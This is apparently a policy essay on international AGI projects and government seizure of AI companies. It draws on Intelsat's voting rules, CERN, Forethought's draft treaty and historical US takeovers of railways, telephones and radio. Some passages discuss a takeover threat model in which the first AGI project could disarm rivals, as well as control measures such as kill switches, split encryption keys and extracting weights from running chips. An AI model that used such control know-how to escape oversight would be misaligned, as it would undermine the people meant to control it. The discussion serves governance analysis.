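Congress settled on a private company that the government could influence. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* authorised the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, and reserved half of its shares for telephone and telegraph companies that the FCC approved. Anyone else could buy the other half, but no single investor outside the industry could own more than 10 per cent of the company. Foreigners could hold at most a fifth of the public half. COMSAT raised $200 million from its first share sale in June 1964, and investors wanted more shares than it offered. AT&T bought about 29 per cent.

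COMSAT had fifteen directors, all US citizens. The telephone and telegraph companies elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. No telephone company could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could choose at most a fifth of the board despite its much larger shareholding.

The government's power over COMSAT went well beyond its three directors. The president supervised the company's dealings with foreign governments, NASA launched COMSAT's satellites for a fee, the FCC had to approve their technical design, and Congress could change the Act at any time. COMSAT still ran its own business and chose most of its suppliers, so whether it counts as state-run depends on how much weight one gives to the government's initial decision that the network should cover the whole world.

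### What Intelsat's members paid and received

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. They negotiated with the United States as a bloc to get better terms. The Americans kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks because they expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and poorer countries to demand one vote per country. They also insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. The agreement opened for signature on August 20, 1964, two years after Congress had created COMSAT.

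The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces the terms under which each member's quota determined its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The negotiators expected the satellites and their control facilities to cost $200 million. The United States, with a quota of 61 per cent, was therefore due to pay $122 million, Britain $16.8 million and the Vatican $100,000.

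The quotas were based on estimates of long-distance telephone traffic. These included domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

In return, members could use the satellites at a standard charge. This covered running costs, replacement satellites and a return on capital, which members shared in proportion to their quotas. Members could own their own ground stations. COMSAT, as manager, had to buy the best equipment at the best price, and could favour suppliers from particular member countries only when their bids were as good as any other.

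The agreement also let members use inventions from jointly funded contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own equipment. It excluded all inventions to do with rockets, the part of the technology that could also carry nuclear warheads. These terms were narrower than the free access to all inventions and technical information that MacAskill and Hadshar describe.

### The voting rules

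MacAskill and Hadshar give the initial American share of the votes as 60.1 per cent and its guaranteed minimum as 50.5 per cent, but these figures cannot both be right. Existing members' quotas shrank in proportion when new members joined, and newcomers could take at most 17 per cent in total, so an initial share of 60.1 per cent could have fallen to 60.1 × 0.83, or 49.9 per cent. The annex to the agreement puts the American quota at 61 per cent, which gives a minimum of 50.6 per cent. The United States kept its majority because of the 17 per cent cap, not because any clause guaranteed one, and this held as long as it kept paying its share of any extra costs.

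The governing committee took ordinary decisions by a majority of votes cast, so the United States could win alone once enough other members were present. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, needed the largest member's votes plus 12.5 more. Some of these needed only 8.5 more if they concerned the first satellites or the first global network and the committee had not agreed within 60 days.

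| | At the start | If newcomers held 17 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Japan and Australia | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |
| Votes needed for the fourteen kinds of decision | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| Votes needed for some of them after 60 days | 69.5 | 59.1 |

At first, the United States needed European support for an important decision, because Canada, Japan and Australia together could add only 8.5 votes. A united Europe could block the decision, but not if Britain, France or Germany sided with the United States. After 60 days, the votes of Canada, Japan and Australia were exactly enough for the United States to pass it without European support.

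The European veto was also weaker than it looked. Once newcomers held about 4.4 per cent of the votes, they and the three non-European allies could together give the United States the 12.5 votes it needed. All of them would have had to agree, but many of the newcomers were developing countries that wanted the network as much as the United States did. The other members could never outvote the United States, whoever joined.

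In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously. This may mean that the members usually agreed, or that the Europeans saw little point in voting against a country with a permanent majority.

### How the United States lost its majority

Early Bird, Intelsat's first satellite, went into orbit in April 1965 and could carry 240 telephone calls between Europe and North America. The network reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing, though the 1964 agreement had aimed for late 1967.

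The United States had obtained its favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them. The 1964 agreement called for a permanent agreement by January 1970, but the talks began only in 1969 and the new rules did not take effect until February 1973. The old rules stayed in force until then, so the delay suited the United States.

The 1973 rules capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much Americans used the network. They also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, while a board with votes weighted by investment ran the business. COMSAT had both managed the system and cast the American votes, which the Europeans disliked. By 1979 it had stopped managing the system. Members could now set up regional networks after consulting Intelsat.

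The Europeans still needed a way to launch their satellites. In 1965 the American government had barred communications satellites outside Intelsat from being launched in the United States. France and Germany did get an American rocket for their Symphonie satellite in 1974, but had to agree not to use the satellite commercially. The American monopoly on Western rockets had protected Intelsat from competition, but these strict terms helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Their regional network, Eutelsat, launched its first satellite in 1983.

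The Soviet Union and eight allies founded Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat in 1971. Each member had one vote, and the preamble to the founding agreement emphasises the sovereignty and equality of states. Intersputnik remained tiny, while Intelsat had more than a hundred members by the mid-1980s. Most countries seem to have cared more about whom they could call than about voting rights. However, the two organisations did not compete on equal terms, because most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic and Moscow had less use for a global network.

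Intelsat's more serious competitors came from the West. Canada launched a domestic communications satellite in 1972, President Reagan let American companies compete with Intelsat in 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. Competition drove down prices on the busy routes between rich countries. Intelsat could not charge poor countries more for the same service, so they got the lower prices too. Rich members lost interest in paying for this after the Cold War. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Private equity firms bought it in 2005, it went bankrupt in 2020, and the Luxembourg satellite company SES took it over in 2025.

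### CERN as an alternative model

People who want governments to build AI together often cite CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Its members contribute according to national income and have one vote each on its council. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Members receive no dividends, though their companies can bid for its contracts.

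Tim Berners-Lee began developing the World Wide Web, CERN's best-known invention, at the laboratory in 1989. In 1993 CERN gave up its rights to the software so that anyone could use it. The Web might not have spread if CERN had charged for it, but the governments that paid for the laboratory earned nothing directly from one of the most valuable technologies of the century.

An AGI project under CERN's rules would have to publish its model weights or abandon CERN's main principle. The United States would also be expected to contribute the most money for the same vote as Portugal. CERN is a better model for joint research on AI safety, where countries gain from sharing results with rivals. When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, invoked CERN in February 2025, she was announcing large data centres for European researchers and companies to share, not a joint project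 to build AGI.

### The case for an Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar offer Intelsat as a useful addition to the usual models, the Manhattan Project and CERN, because they expect most uses of AGI to be commercial, though they do not claim it is clearly better than either. They would start with a few allies and an interim agreement, and offer other countries membership later, perhaps with less access to the technology. The United States would keep most of the votes but need some allied support for important decisions. Private companies would do the development under contract, as they did for Intelsat. MacAskill and Hadshar argue only that Intelsat would be a good model if governments wanted a joint project, not that such a project would be better than leaving AGI to companies.

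They think the United States might agree because it has done so before. In the early 1960s it could have built a satellite network alone and was under little foreign pressure to share one, but imposing a network on other countries would have won it fewer friends. The United States depends more on allies today. The Dutch company ASML alone supplies machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. A joint project could secure these supplies and attract foreign researchers who would not work for an American one.

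Intelsat also let the government change which technology was built. AT&T would have launched medium-orbit satellites, but Intelsat chose geosynchronous ones. MacAskill and Hadshar hope that a joint AGI project could similarly favour safe and useful applications. That would be harder now, because AT&T had only experimental satellites when Congress created COMSAT, while AI companies already have paying customers worldwide and investors who would want compensation.

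#### If the first project became a world government

In *AGI and World Government* (2026), Forethought gives a more dramatic reason for a joint project. If AGI quickly improved itself into superintelligence, whoever controlled it might be able to disarm every army and stop anyone else from building a competitor. The first AGI project would then in effect be a world government. Forethought does not predict this, but thinks the possibility should affect how governments design a project.

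Forethought thinks a company is less likely to become a world government because its own government would probably seize it first. A project owned by a single government would have no such check. If several democracies shared control and one turned authoritarian, the others could resist. Forethought would fix each country's votes in advance, because if votes depended on population, a country could create millions of digital citizens and take over. It would also make the arrangement temporary, so that people could design a permanent one later with AGI's help.

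Forethought defends limiting control to democracies partly by counting the people represented. Replacing one dictator with a coalition of hundreds of millions increases that number more than a hundred-million-fold, while extending control to everyone on Earth increases it only about another tenfold. This is a strange way to measure representation, because more than seven billion people would still have no say. The feasibility argument is much better, because the United States would almost certainly refuse a global democracy in which it had about 4 per cent of the votes.

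#### A draft treaty

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence), plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Members would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations unless the project approved and monitored them. If the largest runs have kept growing fourfold a year since mid-2025, companies probably passed that limit in early 2026.

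The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other founders would share 15 per cent. The draft reserves 10 per cent for countries that keep to the rules, including those outside the project. The remaining 23 per cent would be sold to other members in stages. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes.

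That two-thirds rule might not restrain the United States. If unsold shares carried no votes, only 77 of the 100 shares would count at the start. The American share of the vote would then be 52/77, or 67.5 per cent, enough to take every major decision alone. Forethought's summary adds that two thirds of the founding members must agree, which would solve the problem, but the draft treaty leaves this out. Intelsat had the better rule, because it always required a fixed number of votes on top of the largest member's.

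As physical safeguards, the proposal would also put half of the computing power outside the United States and let the leaders of every founding country use a kill switch on the data centres. The project would encrypt its models and give each founder a piece. One suitable method, Shamir's secret sharing, can split a decryption key into nine pieces so that any six recover it and five reveal nothing. It hides the key in a polynomial of degree five, which six points determine exactly, while five points are consistent with every possible key.

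Forethought has become less sure since the note was first written that governments should attempt any of this. It now thinks that AI may improve itself less explosively than it had feared, and that companies may have good commercial reasons to make their systems controllable. It also worries about bureaucracy and about concentrating power in one project.

### Military value and secrets

Intelsat could remain civilian because armed forces had their own satellites and the United States kept its rocket technology to itself. AGI cannot be divided this way, because the same model might write software for a bank and find weaknesses in an enemy's air defences. Sharing its weights would share both abilities. The project could let allies use the model without giving them the weights, but they would then depend on whoever ran the model.

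MacAskill and Hadshar suggest restricting membership to the Five Eyes if necessary, since these countries already trust one another with secrets. But even close allies cannot take this for granted. Congress ended atomic cooperation with Britain in 1946, without having seen the two countries' wartime agreement. With Intelsat, Congress had already passed a law directing COMSAT to work with other countries two years before the organisation existed. An American president who wanted a joint AGI project to last would do well to get similar legislation first.

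Every additional country brings more people who could leak or steal secrets. Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries could keep its secrets, and even in a small alliance each country has to rely on its partners' background checks. The Americans let Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, into Los Alamos on Britain's assurance that he was not a security risk.

A later case is a closer parallel to AGI. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to jointly enrich uranium using centrifuges, through a venture called Urenco. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors, where he could see the designs. He left for Pakistan in 1975 and used what he had taken to help build the country's bomb programme. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. An AGI project would probably also rely on contractors in several countries,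 and its weights would be easier to use than centrifuge designs.

### How long an agreement would take

Bostrom expects a new international body to take years to negotiate and to be slow once it exists. Governments set up Intelsat in two years, which shows that they can move faster, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The United States was the only Western country with suitable rockets, it had limited the talks to a few allies, and COMSAT had already ordered the first satellite. By contrast, MacAskill and Hadshar accept that allies who control the supply of chips could hold out for better terms.

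An interim agreement would save time at the start but could be dangerous later. Forethought's draft requires permanent rules within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat missed its own deadline by three years, which did little harm because American dominance was already fading as other countries' traffic grew. AGI could instead make the United States much stronger during those five years, which would leave its allies with less bargaining power in the renegotiation.

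### Whether the host could seize the project

Most of a joint project's assets have to be in some country's territory. Intelsat, for example, had its headquarters in Washington, so the American government could have taken over the building and the satellite controls. It would have gained little, because an international call by satellite needs a ground station at both ends and the other countries owned theirs. They could have cut off the service by pointing their dishes elsewhere.

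A state can use a trained model without its partners' cooperation. If the American government seized the data centres on its soil while the model was running there, it might get a complete working copy, because the chips must decrypt the weights to use them. Splitting the encryption key protects only the stored copies. Specially designed chips could make a running model harder to extract, though perhaps not for a government that could keep the machines and force the engineers to help.

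Bostrom points out that if a private AGI company had data centres abroad and the United States broke its promises to the company's foreign backers, the host countries could seize those data centres as a last resort. The other members of a joint project could do the same on their own territory, but without a copy of the weights they would have no model to run on the chips. The kill switches would be more useful if they worked before soldiers or technicians could disconnect them, but a foreign leader would have to be willing to destroy the project within minutes, based on an early report. The allies could also stop supplying new chips, but this would hurt the United States only if the model it had taken were not yet good enough for the country to manage without them.

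## How governments have taken over technology they did not build

A host country that seized a joint AGI project would be taking it from its allies. Governments have more often seized technology from private owners at home, usually in wartime and usually with some payment.

### What counts as seizure

A takeover is a seizure when the owner has not freely consented. In the United States, seizure usually takes the legal form of eminent domain, the government's power to force an owner to sell. The Fifth Amendment allows this only for public use and with just compensation. For example, if landowners refuse to let power lines for data centres cross their land, the government might force a sale (University of Dayton, 2026).

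Regulation can cost an owner as much as seizure, but it does not give the government the asset. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). This was not seizure, because the government did not get the models or run the company. A company can demand money if it loses property, and can usually demand a hearing if it loses a licence. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a court might require that hearing before the government ended an AI company's licence, but would probably let the government act first if the danger were urgent.

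A company that receives a compulsory order under the Defense Production Act keeps its plant and gets paid for what it supplies. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks courts may be reluctant to enforce an order to build something that conflicts with the company's own product.

Taxes take money without compensation, so a government might try to present a seizure as a tax. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) describes how this would give the government votes, board seats and the power to block decisions. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that this would be a taking whatever Sanders called it, because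 control of the companies was a major aim. If the label were enough, he says, the government could take over a house by calling it a tax payable in land-use rights. Somin accepts that the line between a tax and a taking is unclear in other cases. A tax that companies could pay in cash would be much harder to call a seizure.

Owners can also agree to sell, though not always freely. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* treats the Trump administration's shareholdings as consensual, but Techdirt's *With Intel, Trump Continues His Race To Violate Every Clause* (2025) calls the stake in the chipmaker Intel a gigantic taking.

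Finally, a government can run a business temporarily without taking ownership of it. The United States mostly did this during the First World War, when it took over the railways, the radio stations and the telephones. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes all three takeovers. In 1944, Britain and Canada each took ownership of a company instead.

| Takeover | In state hands | Legal basis | What the owners received |
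|---|---|---|---|
| US radio stations | April 1917 to March 1920 | Radio Act of 1912 | A price for the stations the Navy bought |
| US railways | December 1917 to March 1920 | Army Appropriations Act of 1916 | Yearly rent equal to average operating income in the three years to June 1917 |
| US telephones and telegraphs | July 1918 to July 1919 | Joint resolution of Congress, July 1918 | For AT&T, its usual dividend of $8 a share and cover for its costs |
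| Eldorado (Canada) | From January 1944 until privatisation began in 1988 | Wartime cabinet order | $1.35 a share |
| Power Jets (Britain) | From April 1944 | Purchase under pressure | £135,500 |

### The American railways

When President Wilson took over the railways, many companies were short of money, and heavy war traffic to the Atlantic ports had nearly brought the network to a halt. Most owners were glad to be rid of competition, and the US Chamber of Commerce also supported the takeover.

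William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary and Wilson's son-in-law, ran the system through a new agency, the United States Railroad Administration. He raised wages and extended the eight-hour day to every railway worker. He also raised rates by 28 per cent, but the railways still ran at a large deficit. *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* is more favourable, reporting that they worked efficiently and gained from new construction. They may have been both efficient and unprofitable, because a single manager could send trains by the least crowded route, whoever owned the track, and could also spend more than the railways earned.

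After the war neither the owners nor the unions were in a hurry to end federal control, since the agency had been generous to both. The businesses that shipped goods wanted it to end, and Wilson forced a decision by announcing that he would return the railways on March 1, 1920. Congress guaranteed the companies' profits for six months and promised them rates intended to yield a 5.5 per cent return for two years.

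The agency's engineers drew up standard designs for locomotives and wagons, and railways kept using some of them after 1920. The designs simplified production but did not advance the technology much. Railways were already a mature industry, so they are a poor guide to how a government takeover would affect a technology that changes every few months.

### Telephones and telegraphs

By 1913 the United States was the only major country without a publicly owned telephone system. Britain had nationalised its telephones in 1911. Albert Burleson, Wilson's postmaster general, wanted the United States to do the same, and the war strengthened his case. In 1918 he told Congress that spies might use the network and that a threatened strike by telegraph workers could paralyse it. The president of Western Union, the largest telegraph company, testified that he saw no need for a takeover. Purple Motes'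 *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010) also concludes that no specific wartime need clearly justified one. The House still approved the takeover by 222 votes to 4 after Wilson backed it.

A legislature that grants an emergency power in advance can easily lose its say over what counts as an emergency. Congress's resolution limited the takeover to the duration of the war, and Wilson gave assurances that he would use the power only in a telegraph strike. He used it six days after signing the resolution, although the union had called off its strike. He took over the undersea cables on November 2, nine days before the fighting ended.

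The Post Office did not know how to run a telephone network, so it told everyone to carry on as before. By December 1918 it had handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, had arrived in Washington feeling helpless, but he soon became a trusted adviser to Postmaster General Albert Burleson and told Burleson to set whatever compensation he liked. According to Janson and Yoo, the contract between the government and AT&T in effect guaranteed the company its previous rate of return while the government took on all the risks.

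Higher charges made government control unpopular, and the companies got the network back after a year. Janson and Yoo also think the government found it hard to oversee an industry with such large capital needs and constantly changing technology. A year was too short to show whether the technology would have advanced faster or slower under government control. The takeover did more lasting damage to competition, because Burleson ordered the companies to resume merging, which helped AT&T regain its monopoly. When rivals first challenged AT&T in 1894, growth in the number of telephone connections had risen from about 6 to 20 per cent a year.

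### Radio and the creation of RCA

The Navy took control of radio as soon as the United States entered the First World War in April 1917. It added more than fifty commercial stations to its own network, closed the others and made amateurs take down their antennas.

This takeover did speed up the technology, but through a promise that the government could have made without taking over any stations. Marconi, AT&T, General Electric and a student named Edwin Armstrong each held patents needed to make the best radio equipment, so nobody could build it without infringing someone's rights. Franklin Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the Navy, promised that the government would pay if patent owners sued its suppliers. Manufacturers could then combine the best parts of every design.

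The Navy also wanted to keep radio permanently out of British control, because the main American operator was a subsidiary of Britain's Marconi company. According to an official naval history, *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963), the Navy justified buying the stations of the Federal Telegraph Company, and then most of American Marconi's coastal stations, as a wartime necessity. After the war, Navy secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to make the Navy's control permanent. One congressman told him that he had taken over the commercial systems without Congress's consent. In January 1919 the committee considering Daniels's bill unanimously shelved it.

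Navy officials then turned to General Electric, a private company they could rely on. It set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) later that year. American Marconi transferred its assets to RCA in exchange for shares. The deal was formally voluntary, but American Marconi had little to gain by refusing because the Navy was determined not to hand the industry back to its former owners. RCA's charter allowed only US citizens to serve as directors and limited foreigners to 20 per cent of the shares.

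RCA, General Electric and AT&T agreed to share their patents, which extended the wartime solution into peacetime and gave them a government-approved monopoly. According to *Can (Should) States Control Technologies?*, officials expected RCA to act as if it were under state control, but it held the patents that made broadcasting profitable and acted independently. Broadcasting grew very fast in the 1920s. In 1930 the Justice Department sued RCA and its partners under antitrust law, and two years later they had to loosen their ties. The government had secured an American owner but kept no lasting control over what that owner did.

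### Power Jets and the jet engine

Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, patented a jet engine in 1930, but the Air Ministry showed little interest. In 1936 he and two former officers founded Power Jets with private money. Their engine first ran in 1937, and one powered an aircraft in flight in May 1941. By then the government was paying for most of the work. It had also passed Whittle's designs to larger firms that could produce engines in quantity, and Rolls-Royce became the most important of these in 1943.

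Whittle, then a socialist, suggested to Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production, that the state take over the whole jet industry because taxpayers had funded it. Cripps took over only Power Jets. The private shareholders accepted £135,500, but the government was the company's only real customer and owned its factory, so they could hardly demand more. Whittle gave up his own shares, and in 1948 a royal commission awarded him £100,000, partly to compensate him for them.

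The other engine makers did not want a state-owned competitor. In 1946 the government restricted Power Jets to research and merged it into a new National Gas Turbine Establishment. Whittle resigned that January, and many of his engineers soon followed. They left behind an unfinished turbofan, the type of engine most airliners now use.

British jet engines still kept improving quickly, because Rolls-Royce and de Havilland were building them. Rolls-Royce's Nene was good enough that the Soviet Union bought some and copied them for its MiG-15 fighter. The company the government had taken over faded, and the technology would probably have advanced much less if Cripps had followed Whittle's advice and nationalised the whole industry.

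### Eldorado and Canadian uranium

Eldorado owned a mine at Great Bear Lake and a refinery in Ontario. It had earned its money from radium, which comes from the same ore as uranium. The mine closed in 1940 and reopened in 1942, when the American bomb project began ordering uranium. That year the Canadian minister of munitions, C. D. Howe, had Eldorado's president secretly buy shares for the government. In January 1944 the cabinet took the remaining shares by order.

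The government wanted a secure supply of uranium and control over who bought it. Howe could not tell Parliament what the uranium was for, and this secrecy also affected the price. A shareholder who thought he owned part of a radium mine could not argue that $1.35 a share was too little for one of the few sources of uranium in Allied hands. The owners of an AI company could have a similar problem if much of its value lay in an unreleased model whose abilities the government had classified.

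State control gave the bomb project the uranium and refining it needed. But Canada had also banned private prospecting for uranium, and few new deposits were found until it lifted the ban after the war and guaranteed prospectors a price. By the late 1950s private mines were producing far more than the state-owned Eldorado. American demand explains much of this growth, but the government could not have met that demand with Eldorado alone.

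### The steel seizure of 1952

Wilson had a law authorizing each of his takeovers, but President Truman had none when he seized the steel industry. On April 8, 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and the steelworkers' union hours away from a strike over pay, Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents were to stay and run the mills for the government.

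Truman had reason to think he could do this. According to Bunk, a history website, the government had taken over hundreds of companies during and after the Second World War. He could have used a 1947 law to delay the strike by 80 days, but the union had already voluntarily waited more than three months. He relied instead on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief.

The mills sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act authorised this seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the president seize plants to settle strikes. Being commander-in-chief did not allow Truman to take private property to keep factories running at home. The strike began at once and lasted 53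 days.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, but lawyers now use his separate opinion more than Black's. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. If Congress has expressly or implicitly authorised the action, the president's power is greatest, because it includes everything Congress can delegate.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result is likely to depend on events.
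3. If the action goes against the express or implied will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot restrict.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had laid down other ways of dealing with such disputes.

*Youngstown* limits what a president can do alone but does not prevent Congress from authorising a seizure. Congress has since become less willing to authorise seizures in advance. The president could requisition materials and property under part of the Defense Production Act until Congress let that part lapse in 1953, as Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* points out.

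### What the government must pay

Even a lawful seizure requires just compensation, which is normally fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. *Advancing Computation Of Just Compensation* (McInnis, 2025) explains that courts rely on expert appraisers to value land. Compensation is based on what the owner lost rather than what the government gained.

A government that takes over a business temporarily may owe the owner more than rent. In 1942 the Army took over a laundry in Omaha and kept it for more than three years. The Army wanted only the building and machines, but the owner could not serve his customers during that time, and they went elsewhere. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay for any value the business had lost as a result. An AI company would have a similar claim if the government ran it for two years and its customers moved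 to a competitor.

Governments do not always have to compensate owners, especially in emergencies. In 1952 the US Supreme Court held that the government owed an oil company nothing for terminals in Manila that the Army had blown up to keep them from the advancing Japanese. By that reasoning, a government might owe nothing if it destroyed a model's weights just before a foreign spy could take them. It would probably have to pay if it took the weights to use them.

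#### Patents and trade secrets

The American government can use any patented invention without asking, provided it pays. A 1910 law let patent owners claim compensation for such use. In 1918 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case Marconi brought, that the law did not protect companies making equipment for the Navy. Congress quickly changed the law so that owners could sue only the government. Patent owners can still claim "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot get a court to stop the government or its contractors from using the invention.

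Lawyers disagree about whether the Constitution would require this payment if Congress repealed the law. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) notes that a federal appeals court said in 2006 that patent owners had no constitutional claim when the government infringed their patents. Trade secrets have firmer protection because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that they count as private property. The Environmental Protection Agency had promised to keep Monsanto's pesticide data secret, so it could not use the data to approve a competitor's product without paying.

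### Seizing an AI company

*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) uses Anthropic as an example to work out how a government might take control of a company. Anthropic is a useful example because it disclosed its share structure in 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public.

The government would first need legal authority. A new act of Congress would be safest, because it would put the seizure in Jackson's first category. A president who wanted to act quickly might turn to older laws. The Communications Act, as Congress extended it in 1942, lets the president take control of facilities for wire communication during a war or the threat of one. A 1948 conscription law lets the president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses an order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. Government lawyers could argue that a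 data centre is a communication facility, or that a model is one of those goods. Neither argument is strong, and Rozenshtein notes that courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous laws.

If the president ordered a seizure without a law authorising it, the company would argue that Congress had settled the matter in 1953 by letting the power to requisition property lapse, which would put the seizure in Jackson's third category. The government would reply that Congress had said nothing about AI, so the seizure belonged in the second category, where a real emergency could matter a great deal. Nobody can be sure which argument would win, and a judge would have to decide within days whether to block the seizure while the case continued.

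#### Taking the shares

Porcaro imagines a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could take them all for $200 million, or take 51 per cent for $102 million and still control the company. Anthropic hopes for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it sells shares to the public. At that valuation, taking the whole company would cost about a fifth of annual federal spending, and taking 51 per cent would cost $714 billion.

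Control of Anthropic might cost the government far less than $1.4 trillion because of how the company has arranged its votes. A trust will hold one special share that lets it appoint most of the directors. A company belonging to the founders will hold another that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes. Neither share gives its holder any claim on the profits. Porcaro suggests that the government could seize just these two shares and run Anthropic. A court would probably give them some value, since control of Anthropic is worth something. He thinks the other shareholders might have a surprisingly weak claim, because Anthropic has warned them that the trust may act against their financial interests.

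Porcaro admits that this approach is fairly novel and that a court might be sceptical of it. A court probably would be, because investors who accepted the risk that a trust would put a public purpose ahead of profit did not accept the same risk from the government. The Omaha laundry case also suggests that courts look at what owners have actually lost, even if the government says it wanted something narrower. In addition, many companies' rules cancel a founder's extra votes when the shares change hands, so the law authorising a seizure might have to override those rules.

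#### Taking the weights and the data centres

The government might want to take the technology without taking over the company. A model's weights are hard to classify legally. Musser explains that copyright probably doesn't cover them, because a mathematical process produces them rather than a human author, and that improvements in AI often don't fit patent law either. In practice, the company protects its weights as trade secrets.

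Suppose officials copied the weights and left the company with its own copy. Whether this would count as a taking is unclear. Courts treat physical seizure strictly, and a federal appeals court has held that the government may not demand physical copies of books without paying. Copyhype, a website on copyright law, points out that the decision left electronic copies open. If a court looked at the economic effect instead, much would depend on what the government did next:

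- If it used the weights in secret, the company could go on selling access to its model, and its loss might be small.
- If it gave them to a competitor, the case would resemble *Monsanto*, and the company could claim a large sum.
- If it published them, it would destroy the trade secret. In a case about tobacco formulas, one appeals judge treated forced disclosure as a complete loss of property, while another reached the same result by a different test.

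The company would have trouble proving the first kind of loss if the government kept its use of the model classified.

Congress could decide who sets the price. In *Monsanto* the Supreme Court accepted a system in which companies first had to go to arbitration under the agency that had used their data. A similar system for AI would be quicker than a lawsuit, though an arbitrator chosen by the government might undervalue the weights. Without such a system, the company would normally sue in the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge would hear experts for both sides. The experts would have few comparable sales to go on, and their estimates might differ greatly because a model can lose most of its value within a year when a better one appears.

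Data centres are easier to value because buildings and chips have market prices. But AI companies rent much of their computing power from firms such as Amazon and Google. A government that seized an AI company would get its rental contracts, but to get the rented machines it would have to take another firm's property and would probably cut off that firm's other customers.

#### Why the staff are different

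When the US government seizes a company, it cannot force the staff to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, also forbids forced labour, so employees could resign. Conscription is an exception. Congress drafted doctors into the armed forces from 1950, and it could in theory draft AI researchers. But a reluctant researcher could keep a good idea to himself, which would be hard to detect, unlike a conscripted surgeon's failure to operate.

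A seized company could still enforce its confidentiality agreements. It could sue an engineer who left with its training code, but not one who used general skill and experience in another job. California, where most of the leading companies are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former technical employee of a leading AI company writing as jhallard, argues that losing staff would ruin a government takeover of such a company. No company has a reliable method for building its next model. Progress depends on a few people in each specialism who know what has already failed, and many of them are rich enough to resign on principle. In an invented scenario, the government forces Anthropic to remove its model's refusals to help with military tasks. The staff work less hard, then several senior researchers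 resign and investors and customers start to leave, so the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

Power Jets makes this believable, because Whittle and many of his engineers left within two years of the takeover. But jhallard's main scenario is about one company whose competitors remain free to hire its staff. If the government took over every leading company at once, American researchers who wanted to stay in the field would have far fewer places to go. Many scientists also accepted military control during the Second World War because they believed in the cause, and some AI researchers might do the same in a war. The argument will also weaken if AI systems do more of the research, because the government would get those systems along with the weights.

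When Burleson took over the telephone system in 1918, he left its managers in place and guaranteed their company's income. A government that seized an AI company would have good reason to do the same. It would then depend on the company's managers to tell it what the technology could do.

### How Chinese law compares

Since 2004, China's constitution has also required a public purpose and compensation when the state expropriates private property or requisitions it for temporary use. Under the Civil Code, officials can requisition equipment and other movable property in an emergency but must return it afterwards. The patent office can license an invention to others without its owner's consent in a national emergency or in the public interest.

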